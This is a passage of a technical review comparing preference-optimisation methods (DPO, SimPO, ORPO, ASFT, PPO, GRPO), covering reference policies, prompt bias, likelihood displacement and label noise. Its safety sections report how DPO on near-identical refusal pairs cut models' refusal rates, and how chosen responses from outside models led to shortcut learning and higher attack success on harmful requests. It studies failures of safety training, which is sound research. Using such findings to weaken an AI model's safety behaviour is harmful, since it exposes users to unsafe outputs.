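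The results are also weak evidence of how well DPO could have done starting from the chat models. Wiliński and colleagues ran DPO for only 250 steps, at a learning rate more than 600 times lower than the one they used for SFT on Qwen. They set $\beta$ to 0.5, well above the values of 0.003 to 0.05 that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for DPO on Llama and Mistral models. On Qwen, 43% of the comparisons for DPO without SFT had no consistent winner, compared with 15% for DPO after SFT, as one would expect if DPO had barely changed the chat model.

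SFT's large effect on Qwen suggests that format is not the only explanation, at least if "format" means knowing how to answer a question and stop, since Qwen could already do that. SFT may instead have taught it GPT-5.1's style, or how to adapt an answer to a child.

The data are also consistent with the closeness explanation. GPT-5.1's responses may have been unlike anything Qwen would write, and SFT would have made them more typical of the model before DPO began. The mismatch was greater for Gemma, because the rejected responses came from Qwen and Gemma wrote neither response in a pair. That might have weakened DPO on Gemma, but it can't explain why SFT, which never uses the rejected responses, also achieved so little on that model. An experiment to isolate closeness would have to keep the SFT model fixed and vary only which model wrote the pairs.

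### Changing the reference policy

SFT normally changes both DPO's starting point and its reference policy. Wiliński and colleagues, for instance, used the SFT model for both. The SFT data-volume experiment shows that the starting point matters by itself, since SimPO, ORPO and ASFT have no reference policy and also improved with SFT. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports an experiment that keeps the starting model the same and changes the reference.

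They first varied how strongly DPO keeps a model close to the usual reference model. They used DPO to train two SFT models on UltraFeedback, one based on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2 7B.

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

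Lowering $\beta$ in DPO weakens the pull toward the reference model. This raises the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 up to a point, after which the win rate falls quickly. At the $\beta$ that works best for Mistral, Tulu's win rate is already lower than it was before DPO.

The strength of the pull, $\beta$, also determines whether DPO or ORPO scores higher in a published comparison. ORPO's released Mistral model scored 14.7% on this test, while Zephyr, a well-known DPO model trained with $\beta=0.1$, scored 13.4%. Liu and colleagues got 16.3% from DPO with $\beta=0.01$. They took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard instead of retraining the model, so only DPO benefited from their search.

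Removing the reference altogether, by replacing DPO's log-ratio with the model's plain log-probability, did not work as well. This variant had neither SimPO's length normalisation nor ORPO's SFT term. Its best version scored 12.8%, and its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO and 205 for the SFT model. Small values of $\beta$ also lengthened answers, though less severely, by making the token that ends a response much less probable. The reference seems to help preserve what SFT taught the model about when to stop.

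Next, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference model with a stronger chat model, either Mistral's instruct model or Llama 3 70B. The scores below use the best $\beta$ for each combination.

| Model in training | Itself as reference | Mistral instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

They conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, perhaps because of a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. The results fit this conclusion, but there are only four of them, and Tulu's gain of 0.7 points could be noise.

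Mistral's gain of four points is more substantial, though it may come from copying the reference. Write $m$ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The weight on each pair in DPO's gradient is then

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\mathrm{ref}}-m_\theta)\big).$$

With $\beta=10$, the weight is almost 1 when the policy's gap is one unit smaller than the reference's, and almost 0 when it is one unit larger. With a large $\beta$, DPO therefore trains the policy to separate each pair about as strongly as the reference does, and then nearly stops. Mistral scored 18.7% with $\beta=10$ and 20.3% with $\beta=1$, its best value. The instruct model that served as the reference scored 20.6% without this training, so a developer could have used that model instead.

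*Pre-DPO* first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO and keeps the result as the reference, so it doesn't need a stronger outside model. It then trains the original SFT model with DPO on the same pairs.

The new reference changes the weights from the first step. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If the first run widened the gap on one pair by 5 and narrowed it on another by 5, then at $\beta=0.1$ the second run gives them initial weights of 0.62 and 0.38, respectively. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model was able to learn in the first, and less to pairs that conflict with the rest or may be mislabeled.

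Across the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the second run improved on the first by an average of 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. The method's inventors reported this result, but they also tuned the baselines, and both runs used the same starting model and data, so it is fairly good evidence that the choice of reference model matters independently of the starting model. The gain is also larger than the 1.5 points that separated the four pairwise losses on Llama 3.1 8B, although it requires a second round of preference training.

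## Experiments that vary the bias in preference data

The second run in Pre-DPO puts less weight on pairs that conflict with the rest of the data. But most pairs in a dataset can share a fault, such as a bias toward longer answers. Such a fault can change the ranking of methods only if it hurts some losses more than others. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this happened on Llama 3.1 8B, where they attribute the pointwise losses' poor results to prompt bias.

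### Scores that shift together

Prompt bias is the part of a score that all responses to the same prompt share. Gorbatovski and colleagues measure it as the average score of the prompt's responses in the data. For example, a model might give high scores to both summaries of a simple forum post and low scores to both summaries of a confusing one. This difference between the posts doesn't help identify the better summary of either post.

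Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pairwise loss has the form $\phi(s_w-s_l)$, so adding a constant $c$ to both scores changes nothing:

$$\phi\big((s_w+c)-(s_l+c)\big)=\phi(s_w-s_l).$$

The gradients give the same result. The derivative of the loss is $\phi'$ with respect to the chosen score and $-\phi'$ with respect to the rejected one, so the derivatives sum to zero for every pair, and therefore across all of a prompt's pairs.

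A pointwise loss has the form $\psi_+(s_w)+\psi_-(s_l)$. Its derivative with respect to $c$ at $c=0$ is $\psi_+'(s_w)+\psi_-'(s_l)$, which need not be zero. For ASFT at $\beta=1$, the derivative is $\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l)-1$, which is zero only when $s_w=-s_l$.

Suppose the chosen score is 3, the rejected score is 1 and $\beta=1$.

| Loss | Gradient for the chosen score | Gradient for the rejected score | Sum |
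|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | −0.119 | +0.119 | 0 |
| ASFT, preference term | −0.047 | +0.731 | 0.684 |

Because the scores have a positive sum, ASFT's loss falls when both scores fall together. Lowering each score by 2, to 1 and −1, cuts the loss from 1.36 to 0.63 but leaves the gap between the scores unchanged, so the pairwise loss stays at 0.127. ASFT can therefore remove more than half the loss on this pair without the model learning anything about which response is better.

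Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pointwise losses waste some of a network's limited capacity, because the capacity used to "unlearn" prompt bias is not available for the pairs the network still ranks wrongly. On an easy task the network has enough capacity for both, but on a very hard one it has too little to remove the bias at all, so both kinds of loss perform about equally badly. Pointwise losses should therefore do worse only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

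The proof shows that pointwise losses push on the shared part of the score, which is the first step of this argument, but it doesn't show that the push uses up capacity. It also assumes that the scores can change independently. In a real network, all the scores depend on the same parameters, so pairwise training can change prompt bias as a side effect, as Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge.

### Small networks with and without bias

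The experiment tested the capacity argument on artificial data, with 2,000 pairs in each run. Each prompt was a random number between 0 and 1, and its two responses were numbers representing quality, centred so that they summed to zero. The biased condition added 0.9 to both responses whenever the prompt was below 0.5. The response with the higher number almost always got the label "chosen".

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 8 units to score one response at a time, given its prompt. They trained on 80% of the pairs with $\beta=1$, then measured how often the chosen response got the higher score on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 1,000 random seeds. Because the networks output a score directly, the researchers treated DPO, SimPO and ORPO as one loss, which left two pairwise losses, DPO and IPO, and four pointwise ones.

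Without bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy at every network size. With bias, their results overlapped with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were clearly more accurate with three, and the difference disappeared above four. Each learning rate was chosen by accuracy on the same test pairs used for the reported results, which inflates the accuracies but probably doesn't favor one kind of loss.

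To see whether the networks had removed the bias, they computed an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a statistic that compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. Here each prompt is a group of two scores. With $\hat b(x)$ for the average of the two,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x[\hat b(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}[s]}-1.$$

If two prompts each have one response that scores 1 and another that scores −1, both averages are zero and the ICC is −1, which means no prompt bias. If the scores are instead 3 and 1 for one prompt and −1 and −3 for the other, the averages are 2 and −2. Their variance is 4, the variance of all four scores is 5, and the ICC is 0.6. By the same formula, the response numbers in the biased toy data have an ICC of about 0.66.

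The pointwise losses lowered the ICC more with three hidden units than with one. Under the pairwise losses, the ICC levelled off at a higher value. These results are as expected from the theorem.

The results on language models are less clear. Gorbatovski and colleagues computed the ICC for the best model from each method. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was higher for the pairwise methods, as their account predicts. On Llama 3.2 3B, the results were mixed for both chat and summaries. They think this also supports their account, because the two kinds of loss performed similarly on the 3B model.

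### Whether capacity is the cause

The toy experiment shows that prompt bias can make pointwise losses less accurate, but it is a poor test of the explanation that removing the bias uses capacity needed for hard pairs, because it has no hard pairs. The higher number wins in every pair, so a network can rank them all correctly with a single hidden unit that passes on the response's number, and the pointwise network has three. It is more likely that partly removing the bias distorted the network's scores and put some pairs in the wrong order.

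Because the ICC is a ratio, it falls when the bias shrinks, but also when the gaps inside the pairs grow. If the scores in the second example above become 4 and 0 for one prompt and 0 and −4 for the other, the averages are still 2 and −2, but the ICC drops from 0.6 to 0. A lower ICC for pointwise methods on the 8B model could reflect wider gaps rather than a smaller bias. The scores are also not the same quantity for every method.

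For three of the four pointwise losses, it is also unclear where the bias would come from. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO use the log-ratio to the reference policy, which is zero for every response when training starts, so there is no prompt bias to unlearn and the two gradients in each loss cancel exactly. Bias may develop later, but at the small values of $\beta$ that worked best, the net gradient on it would be small unless the log-ratios became very large. At APO-Zero's best setting on the 8B model, $\beta=0.003$, log-ratios of 50 and −150 would still give the two responses nearly equal weights of 0.249 and 0.238.

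ASFT fits the explanation better. Its log-odds differ between prompts from the start because some texts are easier to predict than others, and it performed worst of the eight methods on the 8B model.

Removing the bias from ASFT's scores does not settle the matter. If $m$ is the average of the two scores in a pair, subtracting it from both gives

$$-\log\sigma(s_w-m)-\log\sigma(m-s_l)=-2\log\sigma\left(\frac{s_w-s_l}{2}\right),$$

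which is a pairwise loss. A version of ASFT without prompt bias is thus already a pairwise method, so if it did better, that would only repeat the finding that needs explaining. The capacity account makes a further prediction, that the gap between the two kinds of loss opens and closes as the trainable capacity changes. One could test this by training the same language model on the same pairs with LoRA matrices of different sizes. For now, the capacity account fits the results without being established by them.

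### Nearly identical responses

Ignoring a shared shift can also be harmful. If a language model's probabilities for both responses fall, those of other responses must rise, and a pairwise loss does not correct this as long as the gap between the two scores is right. By contrast, ASFT's gradients at scores of −1 and −3 sum to −0.684, which pushes the average of the two scores back up.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. To reproduce it in a very simple setting, they fine-tuned a model to give a one-word answer when asked whether it agreed with a statement, then used DPO on a single prompt to make it prefer that answer to another. The table shows the average probability of the chosen answer over ten prompts, before DPO and at its lowest point.

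| Model | Preference | Before | Lowest | Opposite answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | No, Never |

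The largest drop in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of "yes", such as a lowercase one. Harmful drops occur when the chosen and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing.

A made-up example shows how this happens. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector and compares it with a fixed vector for each token to get the token's logit. Suppose these vectors are single numbers, with −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes", and each logit is the token's number times the hidden value. When the hidden value is −1, the probabilities are 26% for "No", 71% for "Never" and 4% for "Yes". If training can change only the hidden value, the only way to favour "No" over "Never" is to increase it. At a value of 1, the probabilities are 11% for "No", 4% for "Never" and 84% for "Yes". The model now prefers "No" to "Never", as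 intended, and the loss is lower, but its most likely answer has changed from "Never" to "Yes".

Real models have many more dimensions, and training changes the token vectors too. Razin and colleagues prove that the principle carries over. The chosen token tends to lose more when its vector is similar to the rejected token's, and the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure from the hidden vectors at each position. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of these vectors over the two responses,

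$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The test of CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) used five groups of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, with a separate training run on each group. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest group. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair did not predict the losses.

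The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests, most of which the models already refused. They sampled two responses to each request from the model being trained and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

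Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made the refusal rate rise instead of fall. The much smaller size of that set does not explain the rise, because less training alone would not make the models refuse more often than before. Adding an SFT term to DPO also prevented the fall, though refusals rose less than with filtering.

The choice of loss therefore affects how much damage these pairs do. In the experiments, IPO behaved much like DPO, but adding an SFT term helped, so methods that include one, such as CPO and the original ORPO, could plausibly do better than plain DPO on near-identical pairs. Pointwise losses might also benefit from their upward push once both scores have fallen. Razin and colleagues did not test ORPO or KTO, which they suggest for future work, and did not run a tuned comparison that would show whether the ranking of methods changes.

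### Length and style

When the two responses differ in length, DPO can widen the gap between their scores in another way that doesn't require learning what makes an answer good. Each score is a sum over tokens, so if the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 4 to the chosen score and 2 to the rejected score, widening the gap by 2. If the rejected response is longer, lowering every token's log-probability also widens the gap, but it makes the chosen response less probable. This fits Razin and colleagues' observation that the rejected response is often longer in pairs with high CHES scores.

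Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, address the more familiar problem, in which DPO learns from the pairs that longer is better and the model's answers become too long. Their remedy, R-DPO, takes $\alpha$ off the reward for every token. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_w-u_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

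When the chosen response is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, so DPO learns less from the pair. In the earlier example, where the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 10, setting $\alpha=0.02$ raises the margin from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers the gradient weight from 0.43 to 0.38.

In practice, both Meng and colleagues and Qu and colleagues found that the penalty hardly changed DPO's length-controlled win rate on Llama 3 8B. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better results for its own variant, LD-DPO, which shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance, but this result again comes from the method's developers.

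Meng and colleagues' length-normalised DPO beat plain DPO only where the chosen responses tended to be longer, which is the best sign that length can change how methods rank. A uniform change per token shifts both scores in the length-normalised version equally and cancels out, so that version can't use the shortcut described above. But the two set-ups also differed in their starting models and in where the responses came from, so length may not be the only reason. A cleaner test would select pairs from one dataset to make the chosen responses longer or shorter.

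*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) makes this kind of deliberate change to style, using a language model to rewrite responses so that one trait, such as jargon or vagueness, is added or removed at a time. For vagueness, the model first makes a response broader and less detailed, then rewrites that version to be more concrete at roughly the same length. If a preference model still favours the vague version, length cannot be the reason. The method tests models that predict preferences rather than policies trained on them, so it can identify a bias that would enter AI-labeled pairs but cannot show which direct loss is most sensitive to it.

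### Mislabeled pairs

Losses also respond differently to a wrong label. Suppose a model correctly scores the better response at 1.5 and the worse one at −1.5, with $\beta=1$. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the chosen response when the label is correct and when it is swapped.

| Loss | Label right | Label swapped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.047 | 0.953 | 20 |
| ASFT, preference term | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
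| APO-Zero | 0.149 | 0.149 | 1 |

DPO's gradient is about twenty times as large on the mislabeled pair as on the correctly labeled one, because the loss treats a wrong label the same way as a mistake by the model. APO-Zero's gradient is the same size in both cases. By this calculation, label noise should hurt DPO more than the pointwise losses, whereas prompt bias is supposed to hurt the pointwise losses more. A smaller $\beta$ brings the scaled scores closer to zero and makes the losses more alike, so tuning could hide much of the difference.

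The toy experiment cannot test this prediction because Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it almost noise-free labels. UltraFeedback's labels surely include some mistakes, yet the pairwise losses still did better than the pointwise ones on the 8B model. Any advantage that pointwise losses have with noisy labels was too small to reverse that result. Swapping a known share of the labels and retuning each loss would measure this advantage directly.

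### Better chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, test how much the quality of the chosen and rejected responses matters. Better chosen responses consistently improved DPO's results when the rejected ones were held fixed, but changing the quality of the rejected responses alone made little difference. Results also improved when both responses got better and the quality gap between them stayed the same. They infer that pairing the best and worst of several samples works mainly because it finds a better chosen response.

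They support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses, and the two responses in a pair are independent, that policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

When $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO learns only to imitate the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

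The limit is much looser at the values of $\beta$ that people use. Suppose there is one good and one bad response, the reference gives each 50%, and the good one makes up 60% of the chosen responses. At $\beta=1$, the DPO policy writes the good response 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of 1.5 between the two becomes $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and the policy writes the good response 98% of the time. DPO can therefore produce good responses more often than they appear among the chosen responses, provided the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones on average. It can't learn a kind of response better than any in the pairs unless the network generalises to one.

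Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. This cannot be true of a language model. In the one-word experiments, "Yes" became much more probable after training on a pair that contained only "No" and "Never". The same experiments also limit the finding that rejected responses hardly matter. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has nothing to learn from when the chosen and rejected distributions are the same, but when the two responses are merely similar, training can make the model worse.

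The experiments tested DPO but not competing methods. Losses with an SFT term train the model to imitate the chosen responses directly, so they might benefit even more than DPO from better chosen responses, but this is a guess.

### Safety pairs from several models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that taking chosen responses from a stronger model, an obvious way to improve them, can backfire in safety training. They fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and then trained each with DPO on seven versions of a safety dataset, all using the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public set of human judgements. GPT-4o rated each model's answers to 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got the worst of five ratings. The results are averaged over the six models.

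| Chosen response | Rejected response | Basis for the label | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen, from SafeRLHF | Model's own | Source | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | Source | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Larger open model | Model's own | Source | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| Pool of six small models | Same pool | Reward model | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Pool of all eleven models | Same pool | Reward model | 22.2% | 4–39% |
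| SafeRLHF | SafeRLHF | Human judgement | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Model's own | Model's own | Reward model | 14.3% | 1–29% |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate on all six models. Each model's average score on general tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by no more than about two points across the datasets. A few scores on individual tests varied more. For instance, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones and 47% with the original UltraFeedback pairs.

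Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the model learning shortcuts. A simple linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and DPO's loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. At a loss of 0.01, the weight on a pair's gradient is also about 0.01, so once the model has learned to recognise the source, it gets little further training on safety from these pairs. Attack success was lowest when the two responses in a pair were moderately easy to tell apart.

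Length, formatting and relevance to the prompt do not seem to explain the 51% attack success rate for the human-chosen version. After retraining, the rate was 49% when the researchers equalised average length, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about five points, so none of the changes clearly helped.

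But the three worst versions also differ from the rest in their labels. They always mark the outside response as chosen, even when the model's own response is a refusal and the outside one is not. The fairest comparison is between versions labeled by a reward model. Among these, the model's own responses lead the pool of eleven by 8 points and the pool of six by 14, compared with a lead of roughly 40 points over the worst versions.

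Even the smaller lead for self-generated pairs depends on GPT-4o's ratings. Wang, Chen and colleagues also used an older test that counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a standard refusal phrase. On that test, attacks succeed an average of 36% of the time with the pool of eleven and 54% with the model's own responses, and the pool does at least as well on every model. The test is crude, since an answer can be harmless without such a phrase.

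Razin and colleagues seem to report the opposite. Their models became less safe after training on their own responses, while DPO worked properly on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models. The starting models may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues' models already refused most requests, so pairs of their own responses were often two similar refusals. The models in *More is Less* had gone through only SFT, and many of them probably still gave both safe and unsafe answers for the reward model to rank. In the varied set, other models wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, so a response's source was a weaker clue to its label than when GPT-4o wrote every chosen response.

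Only DPO was trained on all seven versions of the data, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained with another loss would avoid learning the shortcut. IPO's gradient also falls to zero once a pair reaches its target gap, and SimPO's shrinks as the gap grows, so there is no obvious reason to expect either loss to teach the model more than the shortcut. An SFT term would keep training the model on the chosen responses after the preference loss had fallen to zero, which would help only if those responses were safe.

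## Direct alignment and reinforcement learning trained on the same preferences

In *More is Less*, the safest models were trained on pairs of their own responses, labeled by a reward model. The training used the DPO loss, but the reward model and the model's own responses are parts of RLHF. Most comparisons of DPO with PPO change all three at once, so PPO could win because of its explicit reward model, its freshly generated responses or its reinforcement learning loss. Methods that combine parts of DPO and PPO make it possible to change one at a time.

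| Method | Source of the labels | Source of the responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on human pairs | People | An existing dataset | DPO |
| Offline DPO on the model's own text | Reward model or answer checker | The starting model | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model or answer checker | The model after each round | DPO |
| Online DPO | Reward model or answer checker | The current model | DPO |
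| PPO or GRPO | Reward model or answer checker | The current model | Reinforcement learning |

The same human preferences can lie behind every row, because a reward model can learn from the pairs that offline DPO uses directly.

### PPO and DPO in dialogue

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier comparisons had underrated PPO. Their dialogue experiment used Llama 2 7B and HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons between chatbot answers. DPO trained on the pairs in the dataset. Iterative DPO trained on the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, and PPO trained on fresh responses scored by a reward model. An OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training then scored the answers, and GPT-4 compared them with the SFT model's.

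| Training | OpenAssistant score | Wins, ties and losses against SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53, 31, 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54, 33, 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58, 29, 13 |

GPT-4 also compared the trained models directly. It preferred PPO to DPO by 42% to 30%, and to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, with the rest ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of its comparisons with DPO. A lead of 42 to 30 reaches two standard errors at about 200 comparisons, and a lead of 36 to 28 at about 400. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues still cited the 42-to-30 result when arguing that reinforcement learning seems necessary to get the most out of a language model, but a result from one 7-billion-parameter model and one AI judge is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

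Iterative DPO helps show where PPO's lead comes from. It uses the same loss as DPO, yet closes 0.067 of the 0.107 gap between DPO and PPO on the OpenAssistant score, or a little over 60%. The remaining 0.040 could come from the difference in loss, or from PPO sampling throughout training while iterative DPO samples only between rounds.

The OpenAssistant score may also be too high for methods that trained against a reward model, since two reward models can make the same mistakes. By that score, PPO improved on SFT more than twice as much as DPO did. The difference was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, which chose PPO's answers over the SFT model's 58% of the time and DPO's over the SFT model's 53% of the time.

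The methods shared a starting model and a preference dataset, but PPO and iterative DPO also needed computation for the reward model and for generating text. The methods also may not have been tuned equally. Xu and colleagues studied PPO's training settings closely, while their main experiments on improving DPO changed its starting model and data.

### How PPO's settings changed the result in programming

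Xu and colleagues also used programming problems with test cases, so the reward could be computed without human preferences. In PPO training, code received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. On APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, iterative DPO formed pairs from five sampled programs per problem. If all five failed, it used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

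The table gives the share of APPS problems that CodeLlama 34B solved with at least one of five programs. Each PPO row adds a change to the row above it.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
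| With a moving reference policy | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

The basic version of PPO did far worse than iterative DPO, but adding advantage normalisation, which puts the advantages in a batch on a common scale, was enough to put PPO ahead on all three levels. In dialogue, the three changes together raised PPO's OpenAssistant score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so its lead over DPO there didn't depend on them.

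The moving reference changes the objective as well as the implementation. After each update, the reference weights move slightly toward the policy's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

With $\alpha$ just below one, the reference is a slowly changing average of recent policies. The KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes but no longer keeps it close to the SFT model throughout training. Standard DPO keeps its reference fixed, so some of PPO's advantage in the last row may come from being able to move further from the SFT model.

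PPO didn't always beat SFT. At 7 billion parameters, it was slightly behind on all three difficulty levels, including by 0.6 points on introductory problems. On introductory problems, it was 2.7 points ahead at 13 billion and 5.8 ahead at 34 billion.

The difference was clearest on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. The score is the share of problems solved when a model writes 1,000 programs, checks them on public tests and submits ten. PPO scored 22.4%, compared with 15.2% for SFT, 3.2% for iterative DPO and 0% for DPO. The DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets.

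The model could solve some of the problems before training, so a score of zero shows that the run broke down and is little evidence of how well DPO can do. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, because DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and two programs for the same problem can share most of their text. On APPS, using dataset solutions as chosen responses may have taught the model to recognise who wrote a program, the same shortcut as in *More is Less*.

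Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is unsatisfactory on such tasks even with nearly perfect labels. The experiment supports this for their version of iterative DPO, but factors other than label quality could have limited its performance.

### The Tulu experiments and the quality of the reward model

In another 2024 comparison, the team behind Tulu, a family of open chat models, trained the same starting model with PPO and with DPO on the same preference data, and repeated this on several datasets. PPO scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Most of these tests have answers that a program can check, so the results measure the models' abilities more than which answers people like.

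The choice of data had a larger effect. Across 14 preference datasets, the team got the best results from diverse synthetic data with separate ratings for different aspects of a response. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. They also found that judging accurately which of two responses was better mattered more than the quality of the responses themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' later finding that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response.

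Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, in which a member of the Tulu team describes the work, puts the overall gain from switching to PPO on the same data at 1.2 points. PPO used extra computation for its reward model and sampling. The team then tried to widen the gap by training a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which raised some scores but not others. Adding more reasoning prompts didn't reliably help either. Spangher and colleagues summarise the Tulu work as showing that larger reward models improve performance, which is a stronger claim than the team's account supports.

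Shi and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the quality of the reward model. They argue that PPO lost to DPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment because its reward model started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs. In their view, PPO won in the Tulu experiments because the reward model was good, and on APPS because the test cases gave a perfect reward.

Reward model quality can't be the whole explanation. Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO with the true reward in their film review experiment, and DPO still achieved a higher reward for the same KL divergence. The basic PPO run on APPS also had a nearly perfect reward, yet it did worse than SFT. PPO may need a good reward model to outperform DPO, but the implementation matters as well.

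### Changing only how often the model is sampled

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates sampling from the other two differences. It uses two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one that is trained and one that generates responses. The generating copy receives the trained copy's latest weights every $s$ updates. Training is online when $s=1$ and offline when the generating copy never changes. The paper calls anything in between semi-online.

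The source of the reward is the same in every version, so even offline DPO benefits from it. For mathematics, a program checks the answer, and DPO pairs a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. These are the average accuracies over 50 sampled solutions per problem:

| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
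| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO scores 5.0 points higher than offline DPO on MATH500, while switching the loss from online DPO to GRPO changes the score by 0.6 points. The responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model, since refreshing the copy of the model that generates them every 100 updates works as well as refreshing it after every update. Offline DPO still achieves more than half of the gain over the starting model that online training does.

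These results weaken the broader conclusion that Xu and colleagues drew from programming tasks. With labels from an answer checker, the DPO loss performs about as well as reinforcement learning if the responses come from a reasonably recent version of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues also skipped problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, whereas iterative DPO on APPS used outside solutions for them. The two experiments used different models and subjects, so comparing them doesn't prove which change made the difference.

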